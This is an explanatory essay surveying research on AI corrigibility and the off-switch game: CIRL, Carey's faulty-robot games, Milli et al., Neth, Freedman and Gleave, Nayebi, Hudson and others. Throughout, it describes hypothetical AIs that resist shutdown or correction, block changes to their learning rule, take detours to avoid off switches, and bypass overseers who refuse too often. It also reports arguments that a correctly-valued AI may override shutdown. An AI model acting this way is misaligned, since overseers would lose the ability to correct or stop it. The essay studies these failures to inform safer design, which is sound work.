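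Suppose the AI considers other uses for the field, and its learning rule measures how much people value a place by the hours they spend there. The villagers spend many hours at the bus stop because the buses are always late. The AI concludes that they would like the field to become a bus shelter. It still values its plan at 0.95, as it did when its conclusion was right, but the villagers would value it at 0. They would be better off if the AI shut down. The AI disagrees because it expects that they would then plant an orchard, where each of them would spend only an hour a week.

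One defender of utility uncertainty has argued that an AI in this position is mistaken about whether shutdown is bad for people, and that more capable AIs make fewer mistakes. That argument is reasonable if the mistake is about a fact. But this AI may know exactly how late the buses are and how much the villagers hate waiting. Its rule is to count the hours, so learning more about the village won't change its conclusion.

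The programmers might notice the problem and try to replace the rule with one that also counts what people say. The replacement would lead to the wrong answer by the current rule, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change, just as an AI with a fixed utility function has a reason to prevent changes to that function. Uncertainty about the goal lets the AI revise its view of what people want, but gives it no reason to accept a different method for revising that view. MIRI's 2015 paper had already made this point with its example of a system that investigates opiates.

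The value of shutdown also depends on what people do afterwards. A reader of Arbital's article pointed out that people would rarely carry on without the AI, and would quite possibly repair and restart it. If the AI expects its repaired version to achieve 0.97, it will prefer shutdown to a plan worth 0.95. This helps if the current AI has the right values and the repair makes it more capable, but an AI with the wrong values has even more reason to resist shutdown, because a repaired AI would be better at planting orchards.

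Arbital mentions several cases in which a difference between T and V does not lead to conflict. The two functions may have the same best achievable outcome and differ only in how they rank worse ones, or the AI may care only about a limited task. People may find the AI's preferred outcome good enough not to interfere. The difference may also be so small that the AI would lose more by fighting than by giving way.

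Arbital's more pessimistic claim is that, for any prior anybody knows how to write down, T is likely to be very far from V. Its evidence is that, as of 2017, every formal proposal had been "immediately shot down". Those failures don't prove that all such rules must fail. But corrigibility is worth having even without that proof, because designers have a reason to want a working off switch as long as they can't be sure that the AI will end up with the right values.

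### Which proposal was Arbital criticising?

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) described the Arbital article as MIRI's response to CHAI, and published an exchange in which Yudkowsky defended the argument against Russell. The Arbital article itself doesn't mention CHAI, Russell, CIRL or the off-switch game. It names no author, and its only date is the reference to 2017, so at least that passage was written after the first version of the off-switch paper.

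The article says it targets the use of moral uncertainty to create corrigibility. It predicts that "current explicit proposals" will fail in sufficiently intelligent systems, but names only one, inverse reinforcement learning. It describes this as having an AI assume that the right utility function is correlated with whatever its operators' behaviour tends to maximise. That is closer to CIRL than to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so the article can reasonably be read as a criticism of CHAI's approach. But a note in the article says the problem first came up in the analysis of an alternative to utility indifference, so the criticism seems to have grown out of work on the shutdown problem.

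The article also does not reject value learning entirely. It accepts that a rule which leads an AI to human values is plausibly much simpler than a full description of those values. An assistance game could therefore make it easier to give an AI the right goal, even if it does nothing to make the AI accept correction when the goal is wrong.

### Replies for an AI with the right values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who did his doctorate at CHAI, accepts that an AI in an assistance game won't always let people turn it off, and he thinks this is fine. He gives the example of an angry toddler who wishes its parents were dead. Parents perfectly devoted to the toddler's interests would not kill themselves, because that would obviously be bad for the toddler. Similarly, an AI that understands what people want may see that obeying a particular request to shut down would harm them. Shah treats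 assistance games as a statement of what people want from AI, and says they don't explain how to build it.

Shah also replies to the objection that the AI ends up pursuing a fixed goal. In his view, people distrust fixed goals because a goal has to contain so much information that they expect designers to get it wrong. An AI in an assistance game would collect that information first, and it could take a long time to do so. Shah imagines such an AI as a sovereign, which acts on its own understanding of what is good for people and doesn't depend on their permission. If it had billions of years to improve the universe, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn a single fact that had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the result. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so the delay would lose at most about a millionth of the total value, and learning the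 fact would add more than that on average.

Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion in 2021, when Filan asked him what happens once the AI can learn nothing more from human behaviour. Filan suggested that the AI would then be in the same position as Soares and colleagues' agent. Hadfield-Menell answered that if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the AI had truly resolved its uncertainty, "you do actually not need an off switch".

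A commenter on the forum LessWrong went further and argued that critics want something impossible, a rational agent that lets people change their minds indefinitely without ever concluding that they are confused or not telling the truth. The commenter agrees that Bayesian uncertainty (uncertainty that an agent revises by the rules of probability) can't produce this, but doesn't think anyone should want it. An AI that has worked out what people value will eventually treat their instructions as evidence about those values, and the commenter is willing to call that corrigibility.

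These replies are persuasive if the AI has the right values, as Arbital grants. They are less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust a particular AI. An AI that refuses to shut down because it correctly understands people's interests looks much the same from outside as one that refuses because it misunderstands them. The off switch is valuable partly because people can use it before they know which kind of AI they have.

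The word "impossible" is also too strong. Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent has defects, but it accepts shutdown without any uncertainty about its utility function, so accepting shutdown is logically consistent with knowing one's goal. The commenter's argument rules out one source of unlimited deference, the one Arbital was criticising.

### Replies for an AI with the wrong values

Shah's argument about patience assumes that the AI learns by a correct rule, a condition he acknowledges when he writes that the AI should get the goal right "barring misspecification". If the rule is wrong, a thousand years of study may make matters worse. The AI in the village would have far more data about the bus stop and would be even more certain about the shelter.

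The comparison with the toddler has the same limit. Parents are right that a dead parent is bad for a child, and they know this independently. An AI with a faulty rule would treat its programmers like the toddler whenever they objected to its conclusions, even when they had found the fault. In the discussion that followed, Shah agreed that lacking a reliable off switch is bad for safety margins.

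The LessWrong commenter's answer to this case is that a good Bayesian is never permanently certain, because enough evidence can bring down any probability short of 100%. If people visibly panic and try to shut the AI down without seeming confused, the AI should notice that something very unlikely has happened. The commenter suggests that 30 bits of such evidence would be enough, meaning an observation the AI had given odds of about one in a billion. The AI should then suspect that the truth is missing from its list of hypotheses and look for new ones, as physicists had to do when Newtonian mechanics failed.

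An AI that reliably did this would be much safer than the one in Arbital's argument. But the AI in the formal models only updates on a fixed list of hypotheses and doesn't look for new ones. The evidence a protest provides also depends on how likely the AI thought the protest was, given its model of people. If it expects villagers to complain loudly about any building work, including work they will later enjoy, then their panic provides close to zero bits of evidence, and the AI has no reason to reconsider even if they panic every day.

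One of Hadfield-Menell's two other answers to Filan was that human preferences may drift, so that people's behaviour never stops being informative. This would keep the AI learning, but the need to learn would also give it a reason to keep running. Drift would strengthen the incentive to accept shutdown only if the AI learned more from people's decisions about the switch than from staying on and watching them. Drift also wouldn't help an AI with a faulty rule, which would follow the villagers' changing habits at the bus stop and misread them in the same way as before.

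Hadfield-Menell's other answer has the best chance of working when the AI's values are wrong. He said that results like these suggest it is "probably a mistake" to create systems that end up behaving as fully rational agents. Filan objected that such systems seem hard to avoid. Hadfield-Menell replied that the field had concentrated on achieving goals because AI was worst at that part of intelligence in the 1960s and 1970s. He expects future systems to depend at least as much on managing goals, and to look less like agents that choose the best action given their beliefs.

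An AI of that kind might not take the option of staying on to learn, even if that option scored highest. But the off-switch theorem would not apply to it, because the robot in the theorem waits only when waiting has the highest expected utility. Designers would need another reason to expect the AI to defer, and Hadfield-Menell didn't propose one in the interview. His answer is close to the view of Soares and colleagues, who allowed in 2015 that a solution to the shutdown problem might have to abandon utility maximisation.

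## What happens when the AI's model of human values is wrong?

A robot may also refuse to defer because its designers gave it a faulty model to learn with. The error may be in the prior, the model of the human, or the list of things that can matter to the human.

In 2017 researchers from both camps worked out how these errors affect a robot's willingness to take orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that learn from the orders of an error-prone person. All four authors worked at Berkeley, and three of them had co-written the off-switch paper. Carey then added an off switch to their model and put a mistake in the robot's reward function. MIRI announced his paper as a response to the off-switch paper, whose guarantees "rely on strong assumptions about having an error-free CIRL system".

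### A robot with a sign error

Carey's games are abstract, but his numbers fit the example of a robot redecorating a hall. Painting the door frames is worth 1 to the owner. Stripping the old wallpaper is worth 2 if she dislikes the paper and −50 if she treasures it. The robot correctly believes these two possibilities are equally likely. At each step the owner orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. It assumes she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

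The robot has the correct reward function with probability 0.9, and in that case it learns from her orders as intended. With probability 0.1, a programmer has put a plus where there should be a minus, and the robot believes that stripping the wallpaper is worth 2 if she dislikes it and 54 if she treasures it. The faulty robot doesn't account for the possibility that its reward function is wrong.

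In Carey's example, if the robot has no off switch, the owner has no way of giving orders that would earn her a positive reward on average. The faulty robot prefers stripping to painting however she feels about the wallpaper, so her orders don't change its choice. The robot is faulty and the wallpaper is treasured in 5% of cases, which contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to her expected reward. The other cases contribute at most 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.45. Her total is therefore at most −1.05, and she would be better off without the robot.

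In the next game, the robot has to fetch a steamer before it can strip the wallpaper. On the way it passes an off switch, where the owner can order it to shut down for a reward of 0. A robot with the correct function would take this order as strong evidence that she treasures the wallpaper. The faulty robot learns nothing from the order, because it calculates that stripping is always better than stopping and concludes that she has made one of her rare mistakes. It carries on, and her expected reward is still −1.05 at best. The off-switch theorem doesn't help her, because it requires the robot to give the harmful outcome a nonzero probability, which this robot doesn't do.

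### Forcing the robot to obey, or paying it to

The programmers could instead hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the owner tells it to. She can then order it to paint the door frames, and order it to shut down if it goes for the steamer instead. A working robot paints, which is worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0. Her expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She could do better by ordering the wallpaper stripped whenever she dislikes it, but Carey needed only one strategy with a positive value.

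This works until the robot finds a way around the switch. Suppose it can fetch the steamer just as easily through the garden. The robot knows about its own hard-coding and knows that the owner occasionally gives a random order. Going through the garden avoids the small chance that she will shut it down by mistake as it passes the switch. The faulty robot therefore takes the garden route, and the owner loses her treasured wallpaper as before.

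Carey tries two ways of rewarding the robot for staying near the switch. In the 2018 version of the paper, which has the same games, the first is a flat reward of 100 for shutting down. That is more than even the faulty robot expects from the wallpaper, so it shuts down. But a sound robot also prefers 100 to anything it could get by working, so both robots go straight to the switch and turn themselves off, and the owner gets nothing.

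The other payment is a simple form of utility indifference. A robot that shuts down receives whatever it expected to earn from the wallpaper once it had reached the switch. It loses nothing by being shut down, so tiny differences between the routes decide what it does. If it loses 0.01 by taking the garden route, perhaps because it has to clean its wheels, the faulty robot passes the switch and the owner can stop it. If it gains 0.01 by taking the garden route, perhaps because it can pick up the post on the way, it avoids the switch and she can't stop it. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since a robot might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

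The table matches each game to the conditions for corrigibility that Carey took from Soares and colleagues.

| The game | What the faulty robot does | Owner's expected reward | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Strips the wallpaper | −1.05 at best | None tested |
| A switch that the robot may ignore | Ignores the order to shut down | −1.05 at best | Incentive to shut down when told |
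| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down when told | 0.9 | None |
| Hard-coded obedience and a free detour | Takes the detour | −1.05 at best | No incentive to prevent a press; obedient subagents |
| The same, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts itself down, as a sound robot does | 0 | No incentive to press its own button |
| Payment equal to expected earnings; detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down when told | 0.9 | None |
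| Payment equal to expected earnings; detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.05 at best | No incentive to prevent a press; obedient subagents |

The condition on subagents is included because the detour can also represent a robot rebuilding itself without the parts that carry out a shutdown. Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent had the same weakness.

Designers could try to adjust the reward so that the robot is exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best way of avoiding shutdown. The theory would then no longer predict which it chooses. They could break the tie by telling the robot to obey its owner, but then it would obey her whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown. Carey objects that this removes the reason for giving the robot any autonomy, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

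### Is this a test of CIRL?

Carey's paper refers to the CIRL framework in its title, but it tests a Bayesian value learner that may follow or ignore advice rather than solving a full CIRL game. In CIRL, both the person and the robot can act, and a solution is the best pair of strategies for the two together. In Carey's model, the owner can only recommend actions. The robot treats her recommendations as those of a nearly rational expert, updates its beliefs about her preferences, and takes the action that scores highest on its own reward function.

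Adapting to the robot wouldn't help the person in these games, though a defender of CIRL could object that it would make her a better teacher. Carey's claim covers every strategy she might use, and the faulty robot strips the wallpaper whatever it believes about her feelings. She might do better if she could act for herself, for example by locking the steamer away, but then her safety would come from the lock rather than the robot's uncertainty.

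The faulty robot also isn't playing an assistance game with its owner, since it maximises a different function from hers. Carey therefore showed that a robot may resist shutdown if its designers make a mistake when trying to build a solution to a CIRL game. He didn't show that a correct solution would resist, but an off switch is mainly there in case designers make such mistakes.

The negative totals depend on the numbers he chose. If losing the wallpaper counted as a loss of 20 instead of 50, the harmful cases would contribute −1 and the owner could still expect up to 0.45. He also chose the 10% chance of a sign error rather than estimating it. But the faulty robot ignores its switch at any of these values, because its behaviour depends only on how it ranks the options.

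A more serious limitation is that this mistake is easy to repair. Suppose the designers make the robot uncertain about the sign, so that it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct function and 0.1 to the faulty one. A shutdown order is then very likely if the owner treasures the wallpaper and the correct function holds, and very unlikely otherwise. After one such order, the robot assigns a probability of more than 99% to stripping being a disaster, and it shuts down.

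Carey replies that designers would have to do this for every possible mistake. The robot would need to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", and no computer can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers would have to use shortcuts, which would need to be free of bugs and let the robot learn the right things in every situation where its values might go wrong. He says that small changes to his games would produce the same failures from a wrong prior, and related failures from a wrong discount rate.

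### What the proponents found

Milli and colleagues had instead started by asking how much a person gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys. In each round of their simulations, a person orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, which could represent things like how long it takes and how much noise it makes. The action's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight that only the person knows. The person makes mistakes, but makes larger mistakes less often. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if the person ordered a different one.

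Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. Its eventual advantage over a fully obedient robot is larger when the person makes many mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn from that person's orders.

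They then gave the robot the wrong number of features. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the correct features, and it still eventually reached the full gain. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a robot that followed every order.

Suppose a robot judges cakes only by their size and sweetness. It can serve a small plain cake, a large sweet one, or one exactly halfway between them. The owner orders the middle cake because it is the only one without nuts. If size and sweetness count in a cake's favour on balance, the robot prefers the large cake, and if they count against it, the robot prefers the small one. No weights make the middle cake better than both of the others, so the robot may disobey its very first order. With a few more features, even irrelevant ones, it could have found weights that favoured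 the middle cake.

Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to err on the side of including too many features. Hadfield-Menell later told Filan that irrelevant features are noise, which a robot eventually rules out, while missing ones can leave it "confidently wrong". However, a robot that considers more possibilities needs more information from people before it becomes useful. He said designers who have probably identified the relevant features, as for a self-driving car, should let the system evaluate each order, while those who are much less sure should have it simply obey for a long initial period.

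A more flexible model would also protect against Carey's sign error. The weights in Milli and colleagues' model can be positive or negative, so if a programmer reversed the sign of a feature, the robot would learn the opposite weight from its orders and behave as before. Carey's robot couldn't do this because its programmer had fixed the sign. But extra features help only if they include the one that matters, and programmers can't deliberately add a feature they haven't thought of.

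Milli and colleagues' results on the human model are more encouraging. If the robot uses maximum likelihood, its actions don't change when it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make her orders most probable and ignoring the prior. The misjudgement multiplies every weight by the same number, so the actions keep their ranking. The theoretically best robot, which also uses the prior, lacks this protection. The researchers concluded that designers may prefer a theoretically suboptimal method because it handles errors in the model better.

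This protection covers only the amount of noise. It assumes that people are always more likely to order a better action than a worse one, and the authors acknowledge that people don't behave according to their model of noisy choice.

### A robot that tests its own model

A robot that uses maximum likelihood will also follow its first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. With a good list of features, such weights exist for nearly every order. Milli and colleagues used this to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, then checks what share of those orders it would have followed if each had been its first. If the share is well below 100%, its list is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

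In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing. Milli and colleagues use the term "policy mixing" for the general method of combining an obedient strategy with an independent one. They recommend that designers aim in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and in the meantime build robots that err on the side of obedience.

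Carey answered with an example of a robot that passes the test and still does harm. Suppose its software uses a single label for turning the hob off and turning it down. Its owner wants the hob off every evening, and during the trial period her choice takes effect. The robot records the same labelled action ten times, its model predicts that action perfectly, and it passes. When it takes over, it carries out the labelled action by turning the hob down every evening. If it confuses its own shutdown with another action, it could ignore instructions to shut down permanently.

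The error here is in the robot's model of its own actions, which is not one of the three kinds of error listed earlier. Milli and colleagues offered their test as a way to detect missing features. Carey's example doesn't contradict that, but it limits how confident a designer can be when a robot passes the test. The robot describes the evidence using categories that may be wrong, so it can't detect errors in them.

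### When the truth is already on the list

A robot with a long list of possibilities and a fair prior can still misjudge what a person wants if its model of the human is wrong. The robot that mistook a tea drinker for a coffee drinker because the tea was on a high shelf had the correct preference on its list.

A comment on the LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may think she is biased against admitting to such a plain preference and that it knows what she really wants.

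Some numbers show how far this can go. Suppose the AI starts out giving vanilla and chocolate equal probability. It believes that people who prefer vanilla ask for chocolate 70% of the time, out of embarrassment, and that people who prefer chocolate ask for it 60% of the time. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the odds in favour of vanilla by 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. After fifty requests the odds are

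(0.7 / 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 2,200 to 1

in favour of vanilla. A better prior only delays the mistake. If the AI had started out 99% sure that she preferred chocolate, it would have changed its mind after about thirty requests, and after fifty the odds would be about 22 to 1 for vanilla.

She could correct it by asking for vanilla, because the AI believes that chocolate lovers ask for vanilla 40% of the time and vanilla lovers only 30%. But she would have to know about the AI's mistake to exploit it. Under these assumptions, a chocolate lover who simply asks for what she wants more than about 65% of the time will gradually convince the AI that she prefers vanilla.

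The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. If an AI believes that people who are happy with its work tell it to stop slightly more often than people who are unhappy with it, fifty orders to stop will make it more confident that it should carry on. The AI starts out uncertain, gives the truth a fair probability, and updates correctly, but none of this gives it a reason to defer, because it treats an order to stop as evidence that people are happy with its work.

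An AI could in principle notice that its model is wrong. Even if vanilla lovers really asked for chocolate 70% of the time, fifty such requests in a row would have a probability of only about one in 56 million. But ordinary updating only compares the two hypotheses, and the vanilla hypothesis fits the requests less badly. To catch the error, the AI would need a separate check on its whole model, as in Milli and colleagues' trial period, and a rule requiring it to obey when the check fails. That rule could not depend on the AI's opinion of what people want.

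### A shutdown module that works when other parts fail

Carey proposed making shutdown depend on as little as possible. He describes a shutdown button as a last resort, for cases where the AI has already seen and refused an instruction and its programmers think it is malfunctioning. Some part of the system has to work for the button to do anything, but he doesn't want this to require a flawless prior, reward function and classification of actions. He would prefer a shutdown module small and simple enough for programmers to verify its code rigorously.

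Such a module would watch for shutdown commands and override the AI's other actions. The AI would also need a small incentive to keep the module and none to remove, damage or ignore it. All of this would have to hold despite a wide range of errors in the rest of the system. Carey's own games suggest that providing an override is easier than giving the robot the right incentives towards the module when its other incentives are wrong. Hard-coded obedience provided an override, but it failed as soon as the faulty robot could walk through the garden.

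He ends by saying that it seems "quite feasible" to describe such systems within the CIRL framework. He was therefore objecting to relying only on uncertainty about values to make a robot defer. A robot could learn its owner's preferences as CIRL proposes and have a separate reason to accept shutdown. He did not design such a robot, and his failed attempts to reward obedience show why a designer can't simply add a reward for it.

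### Deference without uncertainty

Two designs from 2025 try to provide that separate reason. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) divides an agent's utility into five ranked components. From highest to lowest, they reward the agent for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing its task.

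The agent adds the weighted components together, but the safety components have large enough weights to outweigh the task. Suppose waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, with a weight of 10, and the task's value lies between −1 and 1, with a weight of 1. An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 20 points on safety and can gain at most 2 on the task. Nayebi proved that in a one-round off-switch game such an agent always waits, regardless of what it knows about the task or how often the person makes mistakes.

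A sign error in the task's reward therefore does not affect whether the agent waits, provided the designers allowed for reward values as large as the faulty ones. Carey's faulty robot would announce that it was about to strip the wallpaper, and its owner could stop it. In a version with many rounds, any agents that the original agent creates inherit the same five components. If the components contain small errors, Nayebi's theorems bound the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The bound is of little use if the sign error is in the component that rewards waiting, so designers still have to get that component right.

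An agent that always waits also gives up the advantage that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience. In the autonomous car, it would wait for the toddler's decision. Nayebi proved that an agent can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, so his guarantee of benefit also assumes that the person reliably stops any action worse than shutting down. In 2025 he called the design the "first implementable framework for corrigibility". In the version of the paper published in February 2026, he writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" (large language models).

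In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) converts the goal that designers have already given an agent into one under which the agent accepts changes. He points out that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem. His method works for nearly any goal, including a mistaken one, as long as the goal doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself.

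The method gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown or any other update without penalty. It scores each action by how well the agent predicts it would achieve the original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this score immediately and cares about nothing later, so it loses nothing by being stopped afterwards. Suppose fetching coffee is worth 10, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.1, and the owner is about to ask the robot to stop.

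| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | Value under the converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and ignores the request | 10 | 10 |
| Unplugs the switch and would ignore a request | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch and would accept a request | 9 | 9.1 |
| Leaves the switch alone and accepts the request | 0 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by ignoring the request. If hard-coding made that impossible, it would unplug the switch, much as Carey's robot went through the garden. Under the converted goal, it has no reason to lose score by unplugging the switch, because its score is already calculated as if it could refuse the request without a penalty. The bonus then makes accepting the request the better choice.

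Hudson tested this with small simulated agents on a grid. In one test, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down. It could disable the tiles first, but it was supposed to disable only those whose shutdown signals were illegitimate. Agents with the converted goal usually did so. Agents with the ordinary goal, with extra rewards for accepting updates, or with hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In the other test, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large reward for being updated worked fairly well here, but agents that received it often passed over ripe fruit next to them to get updated, which is a milder form of the problem with Carey's payment of 100.

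Carey's last game would still be a problem for the converted goal. If the garden route earns the robot an extra 0.01, that route scores higher even on the assumption that the robot could refuse shutdown without penalty, so the robot takes it and never reaches the switch. The robot remains corrigible by Hudson's definition, because it would go through the garden even if nobody could ever shut it down, but its owner still loses the wallpaper. Hudson notes that his method doesn't discourage actions that block updates when doing so carries no penalty, and he advises designers to set up the signals so that disrupting them always carries one.

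## Does deference hold even when the AI's model is right?

An AI with an accurate prior and an accurate model of the person it works for can still have a reason to avoid shutdown. The off-switch theorem also assumes that the person never makes mistakes and knows everything the AI knows, that there is only one decision, and that consulting the person has no downside. Since 2017, several researchers have dropped one or more of these assumptions while keeping the AI's beliefs correct. In their models, the AI still shares the person's goal, so the person may be better off when it disobeys.

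### When people sometimes refuse good actions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had analysed error-prone people mainly for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. Wängberg and colleagues wanted a result for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. They treated a person who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational person whose utility function sometimes has the wrong sign. Someone who chooses correctly 90% of the time becomes someone who maximises her real utility with probability 0.9 and minimises it with probability 0.1. This let them use ordinary game theory, which requires rational players, and they found that five numbers determine what the robot does:

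- p, the probability that the action is good;
- g, its average utility if it is good;
- b, its average utility if it is bad, which is negative;
- r, the probability that the person allows a good action;
- s, the probability that she stops a bad one.

Acting at once is worth p·g + (1 − p)·b, and waiting is worth

p·r·g + (1 − p)·(1 − s)·b

(The printed theorem has s instead of 1 − s, but the proof gives this version.) The robot therefore prefers acting to waiting if the value lost through mistaken refusals is greater than the harm avoided through correct ones.

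In the cupboard example, p is 0.8, g is 10 and b is −20, so acting is worth 4. Suppose the person stops every bad action but refuses 60% of good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2, and the robot goes ahead without her. If she instead allows every good action and 60% of bad ones, waiting is worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = 5.6, and the robot waits. Even if she allowed everything, waiting would be worth 4, the same as acting. A robot that is inclined to act will therefore bypass people who say no too often, but has no reason to bypass those who are too permissive. This is awkward for safety, because an overseer who is unsure what a powerful machine is doing should probably err towards saying no.

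Wängberg and colleagues concluded that their result was more general than the original and arguably more useful.

If the robot is confident, even a very low rate of human mistakes can make acting better than deferring. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is better once ε is above about 1.2%.

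Neth says an answer might mislead because the line is noisy or because Alice is lying, perhaps to herself. Designers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but an AI that assumed people never mislead would be bad at many tasks that involve people.

If 2% of answers are misleading, asking is worth 39.68 and Rob books the room without asking. Like the robot with the gauge, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could disregard what she said. Neth uses this to distinguish learning from deferring.

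Some AIs might prefer not to get information from humans. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should allow for its own errors. Suppose Alice always answers truthfully, but Rob expects to misinterpret her answers 2% of the time and act on the mistake. The arithmetic is the same as before, and Rob does better by not asking.

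Neth accepts the objection that an AI which rightly expects misleading answers shouldn't always defer, provided the AI's prior is reasonable. But the AI was made uncertain because designers can't write down the correct reward function, and he presumes that the correct prior is just as hard to write down. With a perfectly rational person, even an AI that thought disaster very unlikely would wait, but once answers can mislead, the prior determines whether the AI asks at all. Neth worries most about irreversible actions, such as Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

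He concludes that anyone trying to prove that an AI is beneficial must choose between strong assumptions, whose guarantees may not apply to real AIs, and weak ones, which apply to more AIs but guarantee little. He doesn't reject the broader idea of teaching an AI what people want as it goes along.

### When there is more than one decision

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, extends the off-switch game to many rounds, for example 100, and gives the robot more than one possible action. Neither author was hostile to assistance games, and Freedman had co-written a 2020 paper on their advantages with Shah and Russell.

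Suppose that on the first day the robot offers to clear out the cupboards, and the person tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that she doesn't want the cupboards cleared. But it could also wash the windows, and it thinks she is equally likely to gain 5 or lose 5 each time it does so. If the robot stays idle today and offers to wash the windows tomorrow, there is an even chance that she can gain 5 on each of the remaining 99 days, so staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 × 5 = 247.5. Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

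Part of the problem is that the person has only two replies, so she has to say "shut down" even when she only wants to reject the proposed job. Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait". A rational person who would like clean windows now says "wait" when the robot proposes the cupboards. If she says "shut down" instead, the robot can infer that nothing on its list is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on. The fix is simple, but it works only if she knows what else the robot could do and whether she would like it.

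That becomes less plausible as plans get longer. Over many rounds, the robot may ask her to approve a whole plan, including how it will respond to her later answers. If she wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, a robot that knows this may override her, for the reason Wängberg and colleagues give. Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more mistakes as the plans grow. The robot could instead ask her about one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask very often. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and each question prevents an average harm of 0.2 but uses attention worth 0.5. Asking at every step would prevent harm of 20 but use attention worth 50. The robot therefore takes some steps without asking, although it would still shut down if she told it to.

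Freedman and Gleave concluded that small, reasonable changes to the model can break or restore corrigibility, so researchers shouldn't assume that a proof will carry over to a real system. They also noted that the disobedient robots in their examples usually pause, look for more information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to do what the person has just refused. For example, the robot that wants to wash the windows leaves the cupboards alone. They call this behaviour "near-corrigible" and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, but they don't settle how to define an acceptable degree or measure the remaining risk. Near-corrigibility is reassuring only if the person objected to the proposed job. If she wanted the robot off because its battery was overheating, an idle robot would still be dangerous.

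One commenter argued that the post focused on the wrong assumption, because a robot that knows exactly how a person is irrational will mostly behave well, and serious trouble starts when its model of her is wrong. The commenter also doubted that small steps are safe to approve, since a person could inspect every bit an AI sends over the internet without having any idea what the bits will do. Finally, the commenter thought CIRL provides only "object-level corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the AI's beliefs about its objective but not how it forms them.

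One of the post's authors agreed that misspecification was a severe problem and that nobody knew how to choose the right step size. The author added that they had meant to call some of the behaviour near-corrigible, not CIRL itself. Gleave commented that he wasn't convinced strict corrigibility was desirable, since he would not want an assistant that sought approval for every minor action. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, the researchers who proposed CIRL had never believed it solved corrigibility under the conditions Carey introduced.

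### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption but keeps the others, including that the person is perfectly rational. Five of its six authors, including Russell, worked at CHAI.

In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new. The AI has written code that works on only one of the two systems, and it knows which. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely. The AI can run the code, discard it, or ask her whether to run it, but it cannot tell her which system the code works on.

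| Her system | The code is for | Payoff if it runs | The AI always asks | The AI asks only about code for the new system | The AI always asks and can say which code it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old system | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Old | New system | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | Old system | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| New | New system | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses if her computer has the old system, because a crash would do more harm than success would do good, and accepts if it has the new one. The AI does better if it runs code for the old system without asking, which bypasses the off switch half the time, and asks only about code for the new one. A rational human can then infer that any code she is asked about is for the new system, so she can refuse it if she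 has the old one, the only case where it would crash her computer.

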